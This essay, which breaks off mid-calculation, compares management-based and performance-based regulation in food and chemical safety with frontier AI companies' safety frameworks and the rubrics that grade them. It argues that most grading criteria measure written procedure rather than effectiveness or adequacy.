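# What process-based and performance-based regulation teach about grading AI safety frameworks

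## What are process-based and performance-based rules, and what is an AI safety framework?

Process-based and performance-based regulation are two ways for a government to make firms control the dangers they create. A process-based rule, which many scholars call management-based, requires a firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them, and usually to carry out the plan. A performance-based rule sets a result the firm must achieve, such as keeping emissions below a limit, and lets the firm choose how. Regulators of food, chemicals and workplaces have used both, along with the more traditional prescriptive rule, which names the measure or technology a firm must use.

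The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence. Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are written policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Outside groups grade the frameworks against fixed sets of criteria, or rubrics, and most of the criteria concern procedure. The value of these grades therefore depends on what procedures achieve, and older industries have a long record of the results.

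### Planning, acting and outputs

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided a firm's work into three stages (planning, acting and output) and sorted rules by the stage they target. Outputs include the goods a firm sells and the side effects on other people, such as pollution, injury or illness. Regulators ultimately want to change the side effects, but they can intervene at any of the three stages. Management-based rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules to acting, and performance-based rules to outputs.

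Two hypothetical rules for bacteria in meat show the difference between prescriptive and performance-based regulation. A prescriptive rule might require every slaughterhouse to rinse each carcass for a set time in water at a set temperature. An inspector could check that with a watch and a thermometer, but a plant with a better method would still have to rinse. A performance-based rule might limit the share of a plant's samples that may test positive for a given bacterium. The plant could use any method, such as rinsing, chilling, irradiating or slowing down the line, but the inspector would need a laboratory and enough samples for a reliable result. There is also a real management-based rule for bacteria in meat.

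In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued regulations that require meat and poultry plants to run a system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. Under HACCP the plant itself traces the meat from arrival onwards, works out what could contaminate it at each step, and picks the points where it can stop or reduce the hazard. It sets a limit for each of those points, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. It also keeps records that inspectors may read. The department does not choose the limits or the equipment, and a plant does not need its approval before using a plan.

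Management-based rules differ in whether they require firms to carry out what they plan. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with two American rules that apply to firms in any industry that use large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents requires a firm to write operating procedures and make sure that staff follow them. A Massachusetts law on toxic substances requires heavy users to analyse where the chemicals go in their plants and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. The firm doesn't have to follow the plan, so it can comply without changing its operations, although the state hopes that planning will prompt some changes.

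### The grid of means and ends

The US pipeline safety regulator asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to design rules against rare, catastrophic accidents. The committee found the usual labels for these styles of rule ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and created its own. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) classifies rules along two dimensions. The first is whether a rule requires an action (the means) or a result (the ends). The second is whether it addresses one contributor to the harm (the micro level) or the harm as a whole (the macro level).

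American car rules show the difference between micro-level and macro-level regulation. To reduce deaths and injuries in crashes, the federal government issues hundreds of separate micro-level standards for things such as lighting, braking and stability. To save fuel, it uses a macro-level rule that requires a certain average fuel economy across each maker's fleet but lets makers choose engine size and vehicle weight.

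| | Means: the firm must do something | Ends: the firm must achieve something |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro: one contributor to the harm** | Install a particular type of valve (usual label: prescriptive) | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level (usual label: performance-based) |
| **Macro: the harm as a whole** | Set up and run a safety management programme (usual labels: management-based, but also performance-based) | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards (usual label: general duty) |

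The compulsory rinse is a micro-means rule, the limit on positive samples is a micro-ends rule, and HACCP is a macro-means rule. A law that made a plant pay whenever its meat poisoned someone would be a macro-ends rule. The grid therefore divides rules about outputs into two kinds. The limit on positive samples regulates a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm. Liability applies to the illness itself, but only after someone has fallen ill.

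Some rules fit more than one cell. A regulation may require protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end), and a single industry can be subject to hundreds of rules of different types. It therefore makes more sense to classify each command in a document than the document as a whole, and the same is true of AI safety frameworks.

### Why management rules are not performance-based

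"Performance-based" appears twice in the table, but the term is sound only for rules that set a measurable result. The National Academies found that regulatory professionals also apply it to management rules. Both kinds of rule leave a firm free to choose its own equipment and methods, so both look like the opposite of prescription. People also often use "prescriptive" as a criticism and "performance-based" as praise, which encourages the broader use.

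But a management rule does prescribe management activities. A firm must analyse its risks, write a plan, train its staff, audit the programme and revise it, and may not substitute something else for these activities, however good its results. Such rules, as the National Academies put it, "literally tell firms how to manage themselves". Cary Coglianese, who served on the National Academies' committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, point out in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that management rules do not require a firm to show any reduction in the risk of a major accident. A reduction would be very hard to show because these accidents are so rare and complex.

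A meat plant could have a complete hazard analysis, sensible limits and tidy records and still produce contaminated meat. Another could produce clean meat with no paperwork. Only the first plant would violate a pure performance rule, and only the second would violate a pure management rule. (Actual American law mixes the two, because a plant can also violate the HACCP regulation by shipping contaminated or spoiled food.) Anyone who calls the management rule "performance-based" will mistake the first plant's compliance for evidence of clean meat.

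### What a safety framework contains

An AI safety framework is a document written by the AI company itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Many of these frameworks have a similar structure, based partly on the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

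An AI safety framework usually has four parts. In risk identification, the developer decides which severe harms its models might contribute to and how. In risk assessment, it tests how close a model is to being able to contribute to those harms. Mitigation covers the safeguards it will apply, and governance covers who decides, who checks and how the document changes. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists five parts because it counts capability thresholds separately. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model would pose an unacceptable risk without added safeguards.

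Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a convenient example. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, applies the company's capability levels to a new model.

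Google's framework shows how the parts fit together. One of its four areas of concern is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold in this area if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, compared with having no generative AI, to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests how near the model is to that threshold. If the model has reached it, Google builds safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring of use and verification of users. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It then assesses the remaining risk and supports the assessment with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google releases the model only after what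 it calls "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

### A management plan with thresholds inside it

Nearly all of these steps (identify, assess, plan, review, escalate) are macro-means on the National Academies' grid. A framework corresponds to a meat plant's own HACCP plan, not to the HACCP regulation, whose counterpart would be a law requiring developers to have a framework. Such laws have begun to appear. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice.

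The capability thresholds only weakly resemble performance standards, although they look like the exception at first. A ceiling on sulphur dioxide limits something harmful, and a plant that exceeds it has broken the rule. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a proxy for risk, and crossing it triggers the next set of steps without breaking any rule. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI's policy therefore required stronger safeguards.

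Developers also promise to act, for example by restricting further development and public release, if a model passes a threshold before effective safeguards are ready. The Frontier Model Forum found this promise in every framework that existed when it wrote. Of all the commitments in the frameworks, this one is closest to a performance-based rule, but how much it constrains a developer depends on who decides whether the safeguards are effective and how they measure it.

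The frameworks mostly rely on procedure to decide whether safeguards are good enough. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another edition.) Google likewise doesn't define "acceptable" with a number. It considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and whether other public models are just as capable with weaker protection. Google says that the science is young and that its assessments will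 often involve "some level of subjective analysis". These clauses set a goal, as an ends-based rule does, but include no measurement that an outsider could use to check whether the goal has been met.

Even the parts of Google's framework that sound prescriptive leave the company a lot of discretion. For a model that reaches the weapons threshold, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. The extra protections "may include" background checks, teams that watch for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. Google may also accept a different security level if it judges it adequate.

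Anthropic's policy has moved further towards management. Its first version, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. It also contained procedural promises, such as appointing a responsible officer, as GovAI recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the edition that took effect on 8 July, has main sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and governance, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix.

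If an AI safety framework meets every procedural criterion on a grader's list, what does that show about the risk? The developer has named the risks, scheduled the tests, assigned the roles and promised the audits. In a meat plant, the same marks would show that the plant has written a complete plan. The plant would still have to show that staff follow the plan, that its steps kill the bacteria, and that the contamination that gets through is low enough to accept, with separate evidence for each of these claims.

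## What do the rubrics for safety frameworks measure?

A reader may take a good grade for a safety framework to mean any of four things. One is that the procedure is *written*, meaning the developer has documented which risks it looks for, which tests it runs, which safeguards it applies and who decides. Another is that the procedure is *followed*, meaning staff run the tests and the people in charge make decisions as the document specifies. A stronger conclusion is that the measures are *effective*, for example that a filter against requests for help with a weapon stops most of them. The strongest is that the measures are *adequate*, meaning the remaining risk is acceptable.

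These four claims need different evidence. To check that a procedure is written, a grader only has to read the document. To check that staff follow it, the grader needs records, interviews or other information from inside the company. To judge effectiveness, the grader needs tests of the safeguards, or data on harm with and without them. To judge adequacy, the grader needs an estimate of the remaining risk and a standard for how much risk is tolerable, and no test can supply that standard. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. The filter is effective, but whether the other five are acceptable depends on how many people make such requests, what they can do with the answers, and how much harm the public is willing to bear.

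### The 2024 rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed an early rubric when only four companies had published a framework. The rubric's seven criteria fall into three categories. Under "effectiveness", graders judge whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it. Under "adherence", they judge whether the company will adhere to it, and under "assurance", whether outsiders can check both. The effectiveness category is wider than the claim of the same name because it includes adequacy.

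Graders give the framework a letter on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The letter depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it has for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. To make the criteria more concrete, the rubric breaks them into 21 indicators. Graders could mark every indicator separately, but Alaga and colleagues thought this would often take too long.

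Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways of using their rubric. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion and give their reasons. A Delphi study starts the same way, but participants then see a summary of each other's answers, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. In an audit, the company gives the graders confidential documents and access to staff, and may let them watch safety tests. Audits are slow and depend on the company's cooperation. But Alaga and colleagues expected them to help most with credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which are largely the criteria that a grader cannot settle by reading the framework.

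The table below sorts the indicators defined in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* by the claim that a pass would support. Indicators marked "As a forecast" make it more likely that staff will follow the procedure but don't show that they do.

| Criterion | Indicator | Claim a pass supports | Evidence a grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Clear causal pathways from the measures to acceptable risk | Adequate, as an argument | The framework's reasoning, and the expertise to check it |
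| Credibility | Empirical evidence for those pathways | Effective; also adequate if the evidence covers the remaining risk | Experiments and case studies |
| Credibility | Agreement among experts that the pathways are credible | Adequate, as an opinion | A survey or panel of experts |
| Robustness | Adequate safety margins | Adequate | The framework, and an estimate of how far tests and safeguards may fall short |
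| Robustness | Several complementary methods, in case one fails | Written | The framework |
| Robustness | Stress tests of the framework | Followed | Records of the exercises |
| Robustness | Regular review and revision | Followed | Successive editions |
| Feasibility | Commitments that are possible to meet | Followed, as a forecast | Technical knowledge and other companies' experience |
| Feasibility | Competent staff | Followed, as a forecast | Staff skills and track record |
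| Feasibility | Enough time, money and talent | Followed, as a forecast | Budgets, staffing and deadlines |
| Compliance | Clear responsibility for implementation | Written | The framework or an organisation chart |
| Compliance | Incentives for staff to comply | Followed, as a forecast | Rules on pay, promotion and discipline |
| Compliance | Monitoring of compliance | Followed | Internal monitoring records |
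| Compliance | Named people or teams who oversee implementation | Written | The framework or an organisation chart |
| Empowerment | Access to resources for those who implement the framework | Followed, as a forecast | Interviews and budgets |
| Empowerment | Protection from interference, for example by product teams | Followed, as a forecast | Interviews and reporting lines |
| Transparency | Clear commitments | Written | The framework |
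| Transparency | Comprehensive commitments | Written | The framework |
| Transparency | Reasons for the commitments | Written | The framework |
| External scrutiny | Reviews of effectiveness by independent experts | Written; the findings may support effective or adequate | The commitment, then the reviewers' report |
| External scrutiny | Third-party audits of implementation | Written; the findings may support followed | The commitment, then the auditors' report |

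Going by the main claim in each row, eight indicators support *written*, nine support *followed*, one supports *effective* and three support *adequate*. A different grader might classify a few rows differently, but most of the rubric would still be about whether the company has a procedure and is likely to follow it.

The evidence on *followed* is also weaker than it looks from the number of indicators. Six of the nine are forecasts based on things like money, skills and incentives. The other three cover the company's stress tests, revisions and monitoring. No indicator covers whether the company has kept its earlier commitments, so even an A for compliance is largely a prediction. Similarly, a company can earn the marks for external scrutiny by committing to an audit, whatever the auditors later find.

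The rubric measures adequacy as well as procedure, since graders applying the credibility criterion must judge how likely the framework is to keep risks to an acceptable level. Alaga and colleagues add that industry practice does not set the standard for adequacy. The ideal framework might, for example, forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify its safety. In that case, a company that had adopted every recommended practice would still fall short.

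Evidence for such a grade is hard to find. Alaga and colleagues rank expert opinion below empirical evidence, because experts may be biased and even their consensus would prove little. But Alaga and colleagues also accept that scientific evidence will often not exist for something so new, and that evidence from other fields may not carry over to AI. There is no universal standard of acceptable risk either, so each developer sets its own. Graders will often have to rely on expert judgement, and an A for credibility would mostly mean that well-informed people found the framework convincing.

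### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Alaga and colleagues illustrated their rubric with grades for five invented frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has graded real ones in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and four colleagues (2025), all working at SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

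The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers searching for dangers and working out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will tolerate and the thresholds it sets. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers roles, oversight, audits, culture and transparency. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The criteria within each dimension have different weights.

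Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best score achieved by any company on each criterion. The ceiling was 54% overall. In governance it was 75%, while the median was only 20%, which suggests that many companies could improve by copying commitments that others have already made.

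Stelling and colleagues state that they scored documents. They checked whether the documents contained commitments but did not assess the quality of those commitments. A company could score well for defining its capability thresholds even if the thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also score well for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence.

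SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, drew not only on frameworks but also on documents such as research papers and company reports on individual models. The team later limited the ratings to frameworks to make them fairer and more consistent, since large companies publish more and model reports vary in depth. Frameworks are also standing commitments, whereas a report on one model may describe something the company did only once. The change made the scores easier to compare, but they now reflect less of what companies do in practice.

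Wording affected the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google more often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other graders also counted safety research and reports on models. Google also lost marks when a new edition of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The councils may have kept working as before, but readers of the framework could no longer tell who was responsible.

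Four of SaferAI's criteria concern effectiveness and adequacy. Three require proof or evidence that safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control meet the company's own thresholds. The fourth requires the company to show that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the level it is willing to tolerate. Multiplying the published weights gives the three safeguard criteria 1.75%, 1.75% and 1.5% of the total score and the fourth 3.25%, or about 8% altogether. In two of these areas, strong outside verification can replace the usual marks. No company scored above 50% on any of the four criteria.

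Adequacy is especially hard to grade because companies rarely state how much risk they accept. A full statement would combine severity with probability, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve frameworks contained one. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not give the probability it would accept. Without that probability, even a grader who knew the remaining risk exactly could not tell from the framework whether it was acceptable.

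A high score for audits also doesn't necessarily show that a company's safeguards work. Anthropic scored 75% on external audits because it committed to outside reviews about once a year, but it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers would check only whether staff follow the procedure.

The scoring scale makes it easy to read too much into a result. A score of 100% means that "implementation is exemplary", although the graders did not inspect any implementation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news story about an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, described 100% as exemplary implementation of a company's mitigation measures. A reader of that story would reasonably think SaferAI had checked what the companies do.

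The method is very good, though, at establishing that a procedure is written down. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed all the scores, and the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 results, so anyone who disagrees can check the document. The scores also show gaps that companies could fill. For example, no company scored more than 10% for its commitment to search for unknown kinds of risk. Exact wording can matter legally as well, because California's law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A developer can hardly violate its framework by failing to notify the authorities if it wrote only that it "may" notify them, rather than that it "will".

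### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgement. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Some of the other domains go beyond written commitments. "Risk assessment" covers tests that companies have carried out, and "current harms" covers safety benchmarks and reported incidents.

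For the frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had also printed SaferAI's percentages, but in 2026 its own panel of seven experts did all the scoring. The institute's staff listed what each framework contains, with page references, alongside the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and American state laws. Companies could add information through a survey, which five of the nine answered.

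The reviewers received this material on 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score for 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks grade for summer 2026 |
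|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- (no framework) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- (no framework) |
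| DeepSeek | Not scored | F (no framework) |
| Mistral | Not scored | F (no framework) |

The two columns partly cover different editions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the panel saw a version from April 2026. Anthropic has since replaced both. G42's third place also needs a caveat because, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

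Reviewers called Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They credited it with defined thresholds, a responsible officer, outside checks on procedural compliance and external reviews of its risk reports. They praised the security levels in Google's framework but criticised it for lacking clear decision-making authority and an audit mechanism. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety. Like SaferAI's scoring, these judgements are mostly about the plan and the people in charge of it.

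But an expert panel can consider things that a checklist tends to miss, such as whether a commitment will last. One reviewer thought Anthropic had damaged safety frameworks across the industry by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally if necessary. Reviewers also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar commitments. An expert who doubts a company will keep its word can take that into account even when the current document is detailed and well organised.

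Outsiders can't tell what determined a grade, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and one reviewer may care mostly about thresholds while another cares about oversight. A grade in this domain can also reflect more than the contents of a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher.

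The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Its grade for safety frameworks is therefore good evidence of what companies have written, and otherwise reflects expert opinion. Whether the grades match the companies' conduct is a separate empirical question.

### How to combine the scores

Most people want a single grade, and how graders calculate it can change which framework ranks first. Suppose a hypothetical framework X scores 0.2 for effectiveness, 0.9 for adherence and 0.9 for assurance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company will almost certainly carry out its plan, and outsiders can check that it does, but the plan would do little to control the risk. The average of the three scores is a respectable 0.67, while their product is only 0.16.

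A second framework, Y, scores 0.6 on all three. It ranks below X by average (0.60) but above X by product (0.22). Averaging lets good scores in one area make up for bad scores in another, while a single very low score greatly reduces a product, and a zero makes it zero.

Multiplying effectiveness by adherence makes sense. If a safeguard would stop 20% of attacks when staff use it, and staff use it 90% of the time, it stops about 18% of attacks. Perfect adherence would raise that only to 20%. But an outsider's ability to check a safeguard doesn't directly stop any attacks, so if graders also multiply by assurance, the result measures how much protection outsiders can be confident a company provides. A secretive company with excellent safeguards would get a very low score, which is reasonable for a grade about trust but wrong for an estimate of risk. Letter grades also have no natural numerical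 values, so any calculation with them depends on how graders convert them to numbers.

Alaga and colleagues suggest a product in a footnote, as a possible way to discourage low scores and give some categories more weight. Writing E, A and S for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ for their weights, the formula is:

(w₁ × E) × (w₂ × A) × (w₃ × S) = (w₁ × w₂ × w₃) × (E × A × S)

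On the right-hand side, the three weights combine into a single number that is the same for every framework. Tripling the weight on effectiveness triples every framework's score, and tripling the weight on adherence instead gives the same scores. Positive weights therefore cannot change a ranking or make any category count for more, although the formula does discourage low scores.

The formula Eᵃ × Aᵇ × Sᶜ would weight the categories with exponents. The larger a category's exponent, the more differences in that category affect the result. The table applies several rules to the two frameworks.

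| Rule | X (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | Y (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | X |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.22 | Y |
| Product, with effectiveness weighted by 3 | 0.49 | 0.65 | Y |
| Product, with effectiveness squared | 0.03 | 0.13 | Y |
| Product, with the square root of effectiveness | 0.36 | 0.28 | X |

If effectiveness is squared, Y's score is four times X's instead of a third higher. Taking the square root gives effectiveness less weight and puts X ahead. Whoever chooses the exponents is judging how much each category matters.

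The method of combining scores can affect real rankings too. SaferAI averages its four dimensions, which puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 34% to 33%. Anthropic scores much higher on governance (49% against 35%), while OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and risk analysis. Multiplying the four published scores instead puts OpenAI ahead, by 0.0119 to 0.0110, because its scores are more even. Both results are still assessments of documents, but they show that a narrow lead means little when a different way of combining the scores can reverse it.

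Averaging also hides low domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain on preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If the institute used each company's lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+.

Alaga and colleagues recommend against a single overall grade, partly because their seven criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They say a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. If A counts as 5 and F as 0, that framework would average 3.6, between a B and a C. They suspect that many readers would calculate an average themselves even if the graders did not publish one.

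## Why would a regulator inspect management instead of results?

Outside graders look mainly at procedures because published documents are most of what they can see. Governments can demand records, enter buildings and take samples, but they still often choose to regulate a firm's planning instead of its results. Coglianese and Lazer explain this by cost. Governments have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement, so they do best with the rule that reaches the goal at the lowest combined cost to firms and government. If a government could learn everything about an industry for free, any style of rule would work. It could list required equipment in endless detail, or tax each firm for exactly the harm it did.

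### When management rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest when results are costly for the government to measure and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed practice to suit them all.

| | Firms are similar and stable | Firms are varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based rules | Performance-based rules |
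| **Results are costly to measure** | Prescriptive rules | Management-based rules |

Results are cheap to measure if the government can calculate them from something else. For example, it can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the station burns, without putting a detector in the chimney.

Food and chemicals meet both conditions, because results are hard to measure and facilities differ widely. Laboratory tests on meat take time, and a plant may have to ship the meat before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a single batch, so a few samples can miss it. For chemical plants, nobody has devised a simple test of safe handling, and serious accidents are rare. The US federal rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug makers to sewage works. Even among fruit juice makers, American regulators found that no two used the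 same ingredients, techniques and buildings.

Management-based regulation can fail even when the conditions for it are met. It gives firms freedom because they know more than the government does, but a firm can use that knowledge to protect the public or itself. Coglianese and Lazer therefore call the benefits "potential". The government still has to get firms to plan with the public in mind and to carry out those plans.

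### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The results that matter most in frontier AI are hard to measure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Years might pass without one, but that wouldn't show whether developers were careful or just lucky. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum add that harmful outputs from AI can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for AI with a narrow job, such as controlling a car's brakes, which should pass the same test as any other braking system. For general-purpose models, regulators could measure proxies for harm, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, if those proxies track the harm well enough.

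It is less clear that AI firms are too varied for uniform technical rules. Coglianese and Crum emphasize AI's variety, citing self-driving cars, social media feeds and software that classifies images or text. These products can cause very different harms, so the same rules would fit them badly. But frontier developers are a much narrower group. Only the twelve on METR's list have published safety frameworks, and they build broadly similar general-purpose models. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A regulator could get to know each of these companies well, which would be impossible with 25,000 chemical facilities.

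The stronger argument is that frontier AI changes quickly. Coglianese and Lazer treat an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable over time, and frontier AI technology is not. Anthropic had at least three editions of its framework in force between May 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI announced its first model with "Critical" cyber capability in September 2026. A rule that named the right safeguards for the models of 2024 could easily be useless, or even get in the way, two years later.

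Frontier AI meets the second condition mainly because it changes over time, and much less because firms differ from one another. This affects which kind of management-based rule would suit it. A government cannot carefully read plans from thousands of different firms, but with a dozen developers it could read every framework and even require approval before a developer uses it.

Coglianese and Lazer suggest four things to consider before requiring advance approval: how clear the criteria for a good plan are, how tempted firms are to treat planning as a paper exercise, whether the regulator has useful advice to give, and how much money it has. Canada approves fish processors' HACCP plans in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has fewer resources, checks them later. For frontier AI, the unclear criteria, the temptation to treat planning as a paper exercise and the small number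 of firms all favour early approval. The main argument against it is that a developer usually knows far more about its models than a government official does. Having few firms would also make it easier to keep prescriptive rules up to date, but only if the regulator had people who could write them.

### How a firm decides whether to plan and act

A government that chooses management-based rules must decide whether to require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this choice with a simple model of a firm that cares about money.

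The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs Cp. If it doesn't plan, it faces an expected penalty P1, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If it does plan, it learns M, the amount it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. It then decides whether to go ahead, and faces an expected penalty P2 if it doesn't. Before planning, the firm has only an estimate of M, written E(M).

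The firm can therefore end up with one of three results:

- No plan: −P1
- A plan that it doesn't carry out: −Cp − P2
- A plan that it carries out: M − Cp

The firm first compares the cost of planning, and whatever it expects to follow, with P1. Once it has a plan, it will carry it out if M is greater than −P2, meaning that it will accept a loss only if the loss is smaller than the penalty it expects for doing nothing.

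Without penalties, planning may or may not be worth its cost, and carrying out the plan may or may not be profitable, which gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Is planning worth its cost? | Is carrying out the plan profitable? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| B | No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| C | Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
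| D | No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | No: M < 0 | Both |

In scenario A, the firm's interests match the public's. For instance, factories may join Europe's voluntary environmental management scheme because pollution often means wasted materials. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm might also join for the publicity and change very little.

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on scenario B, in which firms wouldn't look for savings on their own but may find changes that pay for themselves once the state makes them look. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found, although the law didn't require them to.

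In scenario C, a firm starts planning because it hopes to save money, and finds a measure that would help the public but cost the firm more than it would gain. The firm has already done the research, so the government needs to make it act on the results.

Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. A meat company doesn't want to make its customers ill, but investigators often struggle to trace an illness to one plant, so the company's own incentives are too weak. HACCP therefore requires plants to make a plan and follow it.

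AI safety frameworks mix these scenarios. A developer would suffer directly if someone stole its model weights, so it has its own reasons to plan for security and pay for it. But a biological attack would mostly harm people outside the company. Holding back a profitable model to prevent such an attack is expensive, and a developer's promise to do so probably belongs in scenario D.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

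Scenario C has a complication, because a duty to act on a plan changes the value of making one. Suppose a firm thinks that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it, and a 90% chance of revealing nothing useful. The firm can ignore any idea that would lose money, so:

E(M) = 10% × $1 million = $100,000

It will plan if planning costs less than $100,000.

Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it:

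E(M) = (10% × $1 million) − (10% × $2 million) = −$100,000

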